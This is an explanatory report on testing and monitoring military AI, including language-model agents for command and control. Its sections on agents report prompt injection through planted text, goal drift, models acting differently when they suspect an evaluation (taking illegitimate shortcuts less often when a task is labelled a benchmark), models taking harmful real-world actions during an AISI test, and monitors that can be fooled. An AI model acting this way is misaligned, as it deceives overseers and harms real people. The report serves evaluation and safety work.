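In other respects the analogy understates the danger. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, and exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Regulators also responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. In war, no authority can impose a halt on both sides. Each armed force can still limit its own systems, for example by requiring a person's approval after a set number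 of shots, but a force that does so may worry that its opponent has not.

### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched a set of language-model agents for its commanders. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The project builds on work by the software companies Lumbra and Palantir. Palantir's technology also underlies the department's Maven Smart System.

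The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, it is not an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09. But an agent that prepares options also selects which reports to read, which developments to mention and which possibilities to leave out. A commander may choose carefully among three options without ever learning that the agent left out a fourth. The agent's influence is greater because people tend to accept a machine's advice.

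The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but also capabilities on "aggressive timelines". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. The announcement does not describe the tests, which leaves open whether existing methods could deliver what it promises.

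### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

Two months after the launch, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents on testing military AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. They examined each method for assumptions about the system under test, sorted the eight they found into four groups, and compared them with the properties of language-model agents.

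| Group | What ordinary testing assumes | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the system in advance | Testers can divide its possible behaviour into classes and sample each | The agent devises new actions as it works |
| Describing the system in advance | Testers know what inputs it will receive | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Describing the system in advance | Its connections to tools and databases are fixed | New tools and further agents may join after testing |
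| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences spread |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Accumulated memory alters behaviour without any software update |
| Stability | Its objective stays the same | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Combining parts | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send one another messages that nobody specified in advance |
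| Human supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents are opaque, work quickly and delegate tasks |

Some of these difficulties also arise with other autonomous systems, which can face too many situations to test. With agents, it is also hard to group actions into classes for testing, because actions of the same type can have very different consequences. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent that recommends how to allocate forces proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the class "reassign a unit" and might test only the first, but the second would leave the attacking force exposed at its most vulnerable moment.

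Inputs are also harder to control. In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When it detects a gap, it chooses which radar or allied network to query. If testers add bad weather, the agent may consult different sources, and the testers can no longer tell whether the weather or the change of sources altered the result. Language models can also treat retrieved text as instructions, so an enemy may be able to influence the agent by inserting a misleading sentence into a document. Checking the document's format does not remove this risk.

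In the study's example of combining parts, a planning agent splits its work among three others, which separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each may return a sound plan, but the three plans may be based on different locations for the same brigade. The contradiction arises only when the main agent combines the plans, so no test of a single agent can find it. Human staff officers used to catch such errors when they talked to one another, but the new arrangement removes those conversations.

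### Different plans, old evidence and shifting goals

Richard and colleagues imagine two staffs who give the planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. The plans differ because the agent's early choices differed slightly and every later step built on them. They may also take different amounts of time to produce, which matters if a decision is urgent.

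Two human staffs would also produce different plans, and armed forces do not regard that as a defect. Variation is acceptable if nearly all the plans are good. But testers have to measure the variation before they can judge whether an update has made the agent better. Suppose a planning agent scores 70 out of 100 on average, and its scores on the same task have a standard deviation of 8 points. If testers run the old and new versions five times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

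8 × √(2/5) = 5.1 points,

so an improvement of 3 points could easily be chance. They would need 57 runs of each version before a 3-point difference equalled two standard errors. This is a practical problem in current research. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating groups of agents, in which seven had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

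Evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. The naval agent keeps its map across changes of watch and passes both its observations and its inferences to each new officer. For instance, at 2 a.m. it may infer from a vessel's course that the vessel is a fishing boat. By 8 a.m. the map may show only the label "fishing boat", and the agent may have drawn two further conclusions from it. All three entries would look like facts to the officer. If the first inference had an 80% chance of being right, and each later one had an 80% chance if those before it were right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8^3, or 51%.

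Ordinary rules for retesting would miss this change because the version number stays the same. Testers could wipe the memory before each watch to restore the system they tested, but the memory is one of the main reasons for using the agent. This change differs from the dynamic learning of the Pentagon's ground vehicle because the language model itself can stay frozen while the agent accumulates notes.

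Changing objectives are harder still to test. In a third scenario, an agent coordinates several levels of command and adjusts priorities as a campaign develops. If it moves fuel from a northern battalion to a southern one, it may have read a new intelligence report and adapted as the commander would wish, or it may have misunderstood what the commander wanted. The order looks the same in both cases, and lower levels of command will rearrange their own work to match it. Researchers have shown in other settings that agents can gradually drift from their assigned goals over long tasks. They have proposed several measures of this drift, but Richard and colleagues found no established standard for distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation.

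### How errors build up over many steps

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds dependable, but a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. If a task has 50 steps and errors are independent, the chance of completing it without an error is

0.99^50 = 0.605,

or about 61%. With 100 steps it is 37%, and with 200 it is 13%.

Errors are rarely independent, however, and dependence can make the figure much better or much worse. In each of the following cases, the agent makes an error on 1% of steps in a ten-step test:

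| Pattern of errors | Chance that no uncorrected error remains after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% at every step, independently | 61% |
| The same, but the agent notices and corrects half of its errors at once | 78% |
| 10% at every step on one mission in ten, and none on the others | 90% |
| 1% for the first ten steps, then 3% as the task grows longer | 27% |

The third case has the highest success rate because its errors fall in a few missions, which go very badly. The fourth is a serious possibility for agents that must track a growing amount of material. Testers therefore cannot tell from an agent's score on single steps or short tasks how it will do on long ones. They have to run whole tasks of realistic length.

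Treating steps as independent trials can also make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose testers run 20 missions of 50 steps with the agent in the third case. There is a 12% chance that none of the missions is difficult, in which case the testers record 1,000 steps without an error. If the steps were independent, this result would rule out an error rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the true rate is 1% overall and 10% on difficult missions. For many purposes, the testers have 20 observations, one per mission, rather than 1,000.

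An agent that takes inefficient steps may still produce a good plan. It may also reach a plausible plan in a way that should worry its users, such as by inventing a report about an enemy position. Richard and colleagues therefore argue that testers should judge the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer.

When one agent passes work to another, an early error can become harder to question. The first agent may write that an enemy battalion has "possibly" left its base. If the second shortens this to "has left", the third will plan as if the battalion is gone. The way the agents are connected strongly affects whether such errors grow or fade, much as it did with the overcorrection in the column of drones.

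### Narrower claims that tests could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim that an agent system will behave acceptably in command and control. They derive ten narrower claims that tests might support if the necessary methods mature. Support here means evidence good enough to justify confidence, not mathematical proof.

Three of the claims concern what testers can describe in advance. The first is that the agent is trusted only in a stated role and operating envelope, such as suggesting supply routes within one theatre. Makers of driverless cars also state an envelope, but a military system faces an enemy who may try to push it outside. The second is that testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. The third is that a program checks high-consequence actions against written rules before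 the agent carries them out, for example by blocking the agent from reassigning a unit without an officer's authorisation.

Checking the second claim requires reading long records of what agents did, and researchers often give this job to another language model. These judges are useful for finding cases that deserve a closer look, but they are too unreliable for certification. In the first set of agent records that experts annotated to test such judges, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

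The next three claims are about change over time. Testers should be able to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace the change to its cause, and correct it everywhere it has spread. To trace a cause, they can replay a recorded mission, or alter one item in an agent's memory and see whether its decisions change. Correction is difficult. For example, if a vessel labelled a fishing boat turns out to be a warship, the new label has to reach the map, every summary that mentioned the boat, and every agent that used one of those summaries, before anyone acts on the old label. Some of the evidence for these claims can come only from monitoring systems for drift while they are in service.

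The last four claims apply to groups of agents:

- Tests of the assembled group confirm what tests of single agents suggested, and testers can explain any difference.
- Testers can observe and describe the messages that pass between agents.
- They can trace a failure to its origin and see how an error spreads, for instance by planting a known error and following it.
- They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

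A 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, shows why groups of systems need separate evidence. Two models each complied with less than 3% of a malicious user's requests, but the user obtained unsafe results 43% of the time by combining them. The figures do not transfer to command systems, because the experiment tested a deliberate attack, but they do show that systems that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues therefore discuss a rule that reopens approval of the whole group whenever someone adds an agent or changes how the agents work together.

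Where no method can supply the evidence, they recommend making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and putting an expiry date on the approval. An approval might lapse after 60 days, or as soon as the agent gains access to a new database. The decision to field the system must then be made again. This arrangement is useful only if somebody really does withdraw approval when it expires, rather than letting renewal become automatic.

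The study has substantial limits. It is based on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and informal practice on test ranges may be better than the published frameworks. The weaknesses it describes are inferred from comparing the methods with the properties of agents, not from experiments on military agents. The dozen or so experts interviewed were chosen through personal contacts, and much of the cited research is recent and untested in command and control. The study also does not cover what evidence would show that people can supervise these systems. The eight assumptions are best read as a list of possible weaknesses in a test programme, not as findings about any particular programme.

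### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an ordinary recogniser, a language model can often distinguish a test from a mission. Clues may include an unusually tidy scenario or documents that mention fictional countries. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure does not measure how often the model was convinced that it was being tested, or how often it acted on that possibility.

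Anthropic used a stricter measure, examining the model's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Its researchers found such signs in 43% of automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). However, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction, and a tester needs to know both. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within months.

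Some invented figures show what this could do to a test. Suppose an agent breaks a restriction on 10% of missions that it takes to be real, but on only 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, testers will see a violation rate of

0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.0136,

or about 1.4%. In service, if it always takes its missions to be real, the rate will be 10%, about seven times as high. Running 30,000 trials instead of 300 would only measure the 1.4% more precisely. The test itself has caused a distribution shift, and it affects every trial.

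Evidence on real models is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls very tentative, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Testers of Fable 5.2 could therefore get a misleadingly good result on such a task by revealing that it is a test.

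OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations during real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

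These findings are compatible, since the line peralice added revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. They suggest that a model's guess about what testers want may matter more than whether it recognises a test. An armed force has no standard correction to apply, because the same test might make one agent look safer than it is and another look more dangerous. Hsu and Arnesen recommend directly measuring the gap between behaviour in tests and in actual use, which OpenAI has begun to do. A military tester could likewise compare an agent's behaviour in exercises and in routine peacetime work, but would have no comparable record of its decisions in a major war.

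A model can also make the reverse mistake and treat real events as a simulation. During 2026, several organisations found that models under test had acted on real outside systems in ways their operators had not intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's actions in one such incident, at AISI, affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had resumed most of its testing by October.

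Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated AISI's incident in simulation. The model's reasoning often treated the people affected as part of the test, on invalid grounds. The model also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A mistaken belief about being in a simulation therefore does not fully explain the behaviour, and they advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

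That advice matters for armed forces, which make exercises resemble war and often run them on the same networks and software as real operations. An agent that treated a live operation as an exercise could take risks its commander would not accept. The Department of War has not published which models Agent Network uses or how they behave in such tests, though it says the project draws on leading American AI companies.

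If test results are uncertain, monitoring agents while they work matters more. One common method uses a second language model to read an agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. This works only if the actions and reasoning reveal what the agent is doing. Many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's December findings.

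## How is a system monitored once it is in service?

No set of tests covers every situation, so armed forces need to keep checking how a system behaves after they field it. They have to record what the system does, look for signs that its surroundings or behaviour have changed, and decide when a change is large enough to need new tests. Statisticians have had good methods for detecting such changes since the 1950s, but these methods need a steady supply of data, which war tends to interrupt.

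### What the machine records

Ordinary logs record a machine's speed, position, commands and faults. For an autonomous system, engineers also want to know what the software had calculated when the system acted. Both in tests and in service, they use built-in tools to record its sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. The Department of Defense calls this method "cognitive instrumentation".

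Suppose a supply vehicle drives into a ditch. The wreck looks the same whatever the cause, but the records can narrow it down:

| Sensor reading | Vehicle's internal map | Planned route | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ditch | No ditch | Across the ditch | Sensor |
| Ditch | No ditch | Across the ditch | Recognition software |
| Ditch | Ditch | Across the ditch | Route planner |
| Ditch | Ditch | Around the ditch | Steering or brakes |

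Finding the faulty component doesn't always explain the fault. If the recognition software missed the ditch, engineers can replay the recorded sensor reading with small changes and see which changes make the software detect it.

For the loitering munition, a useful record would include the picture, the scores for "tank" and "truck", the estimated position, the software version and any command from the operator. It should also cover the vehicles that the munition assessed and rejected. Nobody gets hurt if it rejects a bus with a score just below its threshold for attack, but from fifty such near misses in a week its makers would see the risk of a mistaken strike before one happened.

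The Department of Defense warns that the recording tools are costly to build, that the volume of data may overwhelm analysts, and that the records may not make a learned component understandable. A log can record that the network gave a shadow a high score for "solid ground" without recording which features of the shadow led to it. The department also admits that resources for such tools are lacking.

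### What reaches people during and after a mission

A radio link can carry only a small part of these records. If a vehicle's camera takes ten pictures a second at 1 megabyte each, it produces 36 gigabytes an hour. A link that carries 1 megabit a second would need 80 hours to send that hour of pictures. The vehicle therefore has to store most of its data and send the operator a summary, which might include its position, current task, next planned action and any alarm.

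The data a system sends determine what its operator can notice. The Department of Defense advises testers of supervised systems to check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator can respond effectively. An alert that arrives after the vehicle has acted is too late for the operator to prevent the action and can only help investigators.

When a vehicle returns, its crew can download everything it stored. A loitering munition destroys its memory along with the target, so only the data it has already transmitted survive. Its makers could design it to send a last picture and its target recogniser's scores just before impact, provided that the link still works. A compressed picture of 100 kilobytes takes 0.8 seconds to send over a link of 1 megabit per second, during which a munition diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres.

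### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the system's inputs resemble its training data. Researchers call an input "out-of-distribution" if it does not resemble that data. One standard detector measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, taking into account which measurements usually vary together.

Take a ground vehicle's steering angle and its rate of turn. Let u and v be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its average, and let r be the correlation between them. The detector's score is

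(u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

On ordinary roads the two measurements rise and fall together, so suppose r is 0.95. A vehicle that steers hard right and turns hard right, with u and v both equal to 2, scores 4.1. If it steers equally hard but does not turn, v is 0 and the score is 41. Neither measurement is unusual by itself, but the combination suggests that the vehicle is on ice.

Other detectors compare the outputs of several networks trained on slightly different samples of the same data, and treat disagreement as a warning. Still others use a network trained to compress and rebuild normal inputs, and flag any input it rebuilds poorly. A capable network may also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, in which case the detector misses them.

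*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simple simulation of a spacecraft being landed by a trained network. Several detectors were very accurate at identifying corrupted sensor readings and abrupt changes of regime. Delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to commands remained difficult to detect. A delayed reading is hard to identify because it was normal a moment earlier, and jamming that delays a real vehicle's position fixes would present a similar problem. The experiment used one simulated craft and one control network, so the detectors may rank differently on real vehicles.

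Methods for recognising unfamiliar objects in photographs are usually judged by the share of unfamiliar inputs they pass as familiar when they correctly accept 95% of familiar ones, as defined in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), a method for checking individual objects missed 41% of the unfamiliar ones in one comparison and 22% in another. Another method, *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), missed 6% and 16%. The two methods worked with different object detectors, so the figures do not strictly rank them.

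These are good results for clean photographs of object types absent from the training data. They do not measure performance on a familiar truck under unfamiliar netting, or against someone trying to fool the detector. Computing power is another constraint. SAM3-O2D2 takes about a tenth of a second per picture, but its components were timed on a data-centre graphics processor, which a small drone could not carry.

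A detector may also stop working when it is used in a new place. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested simple detectors of unusual events on four sets of surveillance video. Each detector learned what was normal from one set, then scored pictures from that set and from the others. On average, the detectors scored a randomly chosen abnormal picture higher than a randomly chosen normal one 70% of the time on the same set and 49.9% of the time on the others. Guessing would give 50%. The network with the best average on familiar scenes had the worst on new ones, apparently because it had learned the details of a particular place.

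Rashidi deliberately used plain detectors, and better ones might transfer better. But an armed force should not assume that a monitor calibrated at its training ground will work in a foreign town. The force would need normal footage from that town to recalibrate the monitor, and may have none when it first arrives.

### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a table can be intolerable in service. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of pictures and the camera takes ten a second, it produces

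0.01 × 10 × 60 = 6 false alarms a minute,

or 360 an hour. An operator who supervises ten such vehicles would receive one every second. The photograph benchmarks allow a rate of 5% per object, which would mean 30 a minute even if each picture contained only one object.

Rashidi's figures were far higher. When the detectors were set to catch 90% of abnormal pictures, they raised a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour from 36,000 pictures. Flagging 90% of the pictures at random would have done about as well. On scenes the detectors had been trained on, the median was still 26,406.

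One remedy is to raise the alarm only if three pictures in a row look unfamiliar. If errors in successive pictures were independent, a 1% error rate would produce a false alarm about once every 28 hours. But a flapping tarpaulin that looks strange in one picture usually looks strange in the next, so the real improvement would be much smaller. The rule also delays genuine alarms by two pictures, or a fifth of a second.

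The threshold may also produce more false alarms for some groups of objects than for others. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, a threshold meant to flag 5% of familiar objects actually flagged between 0.8% and 7.4%, depending on the group. The number of false alarms would therefore depend partly on which objects a vehicle mostly encountered.

Operators who receive hundreds of false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off. Engineers who review alarms only after the mission can tolerate more false ones, since they can sort them by computer and inspect a sample. It therefore makes sense to use a strict threshold for live alerts and a looser one for the stored record.

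### Detecting gradual drift

Inputs can also change slowly, as when autumn arrives or an enemy gradually repaints its trucks. No single picture looks alarming, but the average shifts. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until chance is no longer a likely explanation:

S = max(0, previous S + x − m − k).

Here x is the latest unfamiliarity score, m is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. It sets S to zero whenever the sum is negative, so a long run of normal scores cannot hide a later change.

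Suppose m is 0.10, k is 0.05 and h is 0.5. If the score rises to 0.25, each observation adds 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10 to S. S reaches 0.5 after five observations, and the sixth takes it to 0.6, above h, which triggers the alarm. If the score rises only to 0.15, each observation adds nothing on average.

Real scores fluctuate, so S will eventually cross the limit by chance. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm if the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and are independent of one another:

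| True average score | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no change) | about 930 | about 140,000 |
| 0.15 | 38 | about 125 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 11 |

At ten observations a second, the lower limit would produce a false alarm every minute and a half, and the higher one about every four hours. Doubling the limit delays detection of a large shift by only five observations. If the monitor instead takes one average score per mission, the 930 observations between false alarms at the lower limit may take years to collect, so the lower limit is the better choice. Successive video frames resemble one another, which makes false alarms more frequent than the table shows, so engineers should set the limit using recordings from real missions.

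Mittag and colleagues note that the test works better for sustained shifts than for brief anomalies. A military force would also need a detector for individual unusual images.

Neither kind of detector measures whether the system has become less accurate. Snow may change every picture without making the recogniser less accurate. But a monitor that examines only pictures will not raise an alert when a militia starts using ordinary white pickups. To detect that change, someone has to find out which vehicles the system identified correctly.

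### Changes without a new software version

Engineers normally track a system by its software version, but many other things affect its behaviour, such as a scratched lens, a replacement camera, an updated map or a changed settings file. After 30 drone boats rejected their inputs and stopped during the Navy exercise, the sailors asked in their report for a correction to the software configuration.

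For language-model agents, Richard and colleagues also list instruction templates, available tools, rules that apply while the agent runs, and accumulated memory. They found that monitoring practice is more mature for data than for agents' behaviour. A monitor that checks only the incoming intelligence reports could miss that an agent has stopped consulting one of its sources.

To detect such a change, testers can use the normal variation between runs of the same task as a baseline. In service, a program compares the agent's recent behaviour with that baseline. For example, it might track how often the agent consults each source and apply the cumulative-sum test to those frequencies. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, monitors of this general kind were faster than fixed thresholds at detecting four types of anomaly, including drift from the assigned goal.

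Another proposal is to keep a frozen twin, an exact copy of the agent as it was when the armed force approved it, including its starting memory. From time to time, engineers give the twin a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent has received and compare the two agents' outputs. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 100 inputs. If two runs of the twin disagree on 8 of 100, the extra 4 could easily be chance. Engineers would need about 450 inputs in each comparison before a gap of four percentage points equalled two standard errors.

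The twin can show that the fielded agent has changed, but not whether the change is for the worse. The agent may have changed because it learned something useful about the enemy. The comparison also works only with recorded material, so if the twin tries to retrieve a report that the fielded agent never consulted, the recording will not contain it.

The change is easier to trace to a particular memory if the software labelled each memory with its source when creating it. Richard and colleagues found that deployed systems rarely do this. Adding the labels later may be impossible, because by then the agent may have merged an observation and its own guess into a single note.

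### What triggers a new test

In the United States, the main rules on retesting are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that defines autonomous weapon systems. After the first round of operational tests, testers must check software changes for new operating states, such as "searching", "tracking" or "returning". If an update adds a state in which the loitering munition circles and waits for a better view, they may have to test its behaviour in that state. If the update also changes which states can follow which, so that a returning munition can resume an attack, the whole system may need new operational tests.

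A change in a weapon's environment can require new tests even if the software stays the same, so the service that owns the weapon has to watch for changes in both. If a weapon needs approval from senior officials, they must also verify before it is fielded that a monitoring regime covers changes in its environment, data inputs and use. A variant needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

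The directive gives no number for how large a difference must be. A recogniser retrained each week on pictures of newly painted trucks might never differ much from the previous week's version, yet differ greatly from the one that officials approved a year earlier. Comparing each version with the approved one as well as the previous one would reveal this.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, including its check on monitoring, in cases of urgent military need. The separate duty to monitor the weapon after fielding still applies, but a force that skips the check may field a weapon it has no means of monitoring.

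The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing, gives more detailed procedures. It requires each programme to have a monitoring plan and to set the criteria that will trigger tests after fielding. Test organisations must make it possible to detect drift in the data promptly and support ways to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. The version issued in December 2024 does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because test procedures for them were not mature. It therefore excludes language-model agents, although they are among the systems most likely to change in use.

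The Department of Defense also recommends active testing after a force has accepted a system. Units would run regular exercises in difficult conditions, and red teams, groups that play the enemy, would try to make the system fail. This can reveal weaknesses that routine missions never expose, but it takes machines and crews away from operations and requires continued funding and analysts.

### Obstacles in wartime

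Most monitoring methods need a continuing supply of data. In war, jamming can cut the data link and enemy fire can destroy the machine that holds the records. The missing data are also unlikely to be typical, because both kinds of loss are most common where the enemy is strongest.

Suppose a force launches 100 loitering munitions and receives a final picture from 40. Analysts judge that 38 of the 40 were diving on proper targets, a success rate of 95%. They know nothing about the other 60, so the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 38%, if all 60 were wrong, to 98%, if all were right. More launches under the same conditions would not narrow this range, so the force would do better to recover data from a few of the missing flights, for instance by sending a second drone to watch.

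Even a clear final picture shows only what the munition was aiming at, not who was inside the vehicle, who was standing behind it or whether the warhead exploded. It may be impossible to visit the site if the enemy holds the territory, and each side has reasons to dispute the other's account. Without information about the result of the strike, a monitor can still track the munition's inputs but not its mistakes.

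There may also be too few missions. Suppose the munition chose a wrong target 1% of the time in tests, and the rate has risen to 5% in a new area. The force needs 59 strikes with known results to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If it learns the result of only one strike in three, it needs about 177 launches. Even then, one mistake would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, because a munition that still failed only 1% of the time would have about a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 strikes. The makers may retrain the software several times before the force has enough evidence.

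An enemy can also interfere with monitoring. The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure, so a monitoring programme has to look for hostile action as well as malfunctions. But a good decoy resembles the tanks in the training data, so it gets a low unfamiliarity score. Checking heat as well as appearance, as Ukraine says its software does, makes a convincing decoy harder to build.

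An enemy could hide a large change by making it slowly. Some monitors update their normal average, m, to follow the seasons. Suppose engineers reset m each week to the previous week's average, and the enemy alters its vehicles so that the score rises by 0.04 a week. Each rise is below the allowance of 0.05, so S does not build up, even though the score goes from 0.10 to 0.50 in ten weeks. If m were fixed, S would begin to climb in the second week. Keeping a fixed baseline alongside the moving one guards against slow changes, but it causes more false alarms when the seasons change.

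An enemy might want to set off the monitor's alarms. If a munition abandons its attack when an image looks unfamiliar, the enemy could easily protect a whole convoy by repainting its vehicles. Any safeguard that takes over automatically when inputs look strange has the same weakness. A force can ask a person to check instead, but only if the communications link works.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

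Airlines already monitor complex machines in routine service. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, and many airlines analyse data from uneventful flights to find patterns such as unusually steep approaches. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially, which reveals near misses that no instrument recorded. These practices work because most aircraft return from their flights, fly similar routes thousands of times and belong to organisations that share safety information.

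Much of this would suit reusable military systems in peacetime. A force could download data from every patrol by its drone boats, count near-collisions per thousand hours and compare units. Confidential reporting could also help, since sailors may notice odd behaviour that the boat's software logs as normal. Secrecy is a greater obstacle than in civil aviation because an enemy could exploit a shared list of weaknesses, but units that use the same boat can share reports within a classified system.

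These methods work much less well for loitering munitions. A recorder built to survive the explosion would add weight, and the enemy might recover it. A soldier who reports that a munition struck civilians may also set off a criminal investigation, whereas a pilot who reports a steep approach usually does not. Confidentiality would encourage soldiers to report, but an armed force cannot promise to ignore a possible war crime.

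Medicine has methods for monitoring products whose rare harms are still unknown when regulators approve them. Doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale, and regulators look for more cases than expected. Hospitals have also used cumulative-sum charts to track deaths after surgery. A hospital normally knows how many operations it performed and which patients died, but an army may know how many munitions it launched without knowing whom they killed. Reports of suspected harm can still give warning when nobody can calculate a rate. For example, three reports of attacks on similar buses would justify an investigation even if the number of launches were secret.

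Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing two more practices from other fields for agents. One, modelled on aviation and nuclear power, is to approve a system again when its behaviour changes, even if its software has not. This requires a reliable measure of behaviour, which is easier to get for a planning agent at headquarters than for a munition beyond radio range.

The other is a change-control plan, which US regulators accept for medical devices that use AI. The maker and the regulator agree in advance which changes the maker may introduce without a new approval, and which tests each change must pass. For a munition, a plan might allow retraining on new pictures of vehicle types already on its target list, if the new version passes a fixed set of tests and makes no more mistakes on civilian vehicles than the approved one. Adding a new type of target would still need a full review. Such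 a plan could let a force respond to new camouflage in days. However, the tests would have to include pictures the maker had never seen, or the maker could train the software to pass them.

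## Can a simpler program keep a system within safe limits?

Runtime assurance can prevent some mistakes during the mission that monitoring would often reveal only afterwards. A small, trusted program checks the complex program controlling the machine and takes over when the machine is about to break a limit. One such system has saved at least eleven US fighter jets from flying into the ground. The method suits limits such as a minimum height or a boundary on a map, but it is much harder to apply to the choice of a target.

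### The parts and the switching rule

The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to steer the machine into a fail-safe state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the usual design, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller does the real work of the mission. It may be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot. A backup controller can do only something simple, such as braking or climbing. A monitor compares the machine's state with its limits, and a switch decides which controller's command reaches the machine. Many times a second, they go through the same steps:

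1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the machine would be a moment later if it followed that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.
5. The complex controller regains control as soon as the danger has passed or, in some designs, only when a further condition holds, such as a person's approval.

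The safe set consists of the states from which the backup controller can always keep the machine within its limits. If the machine starts in the safe set, and the switch accepts only commands that leave it in that set, it will always remain within its limits. This does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network used as that controller without repeating the analysis. They still have to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup controller work, but this is easier to prove for small programs than for a large network.

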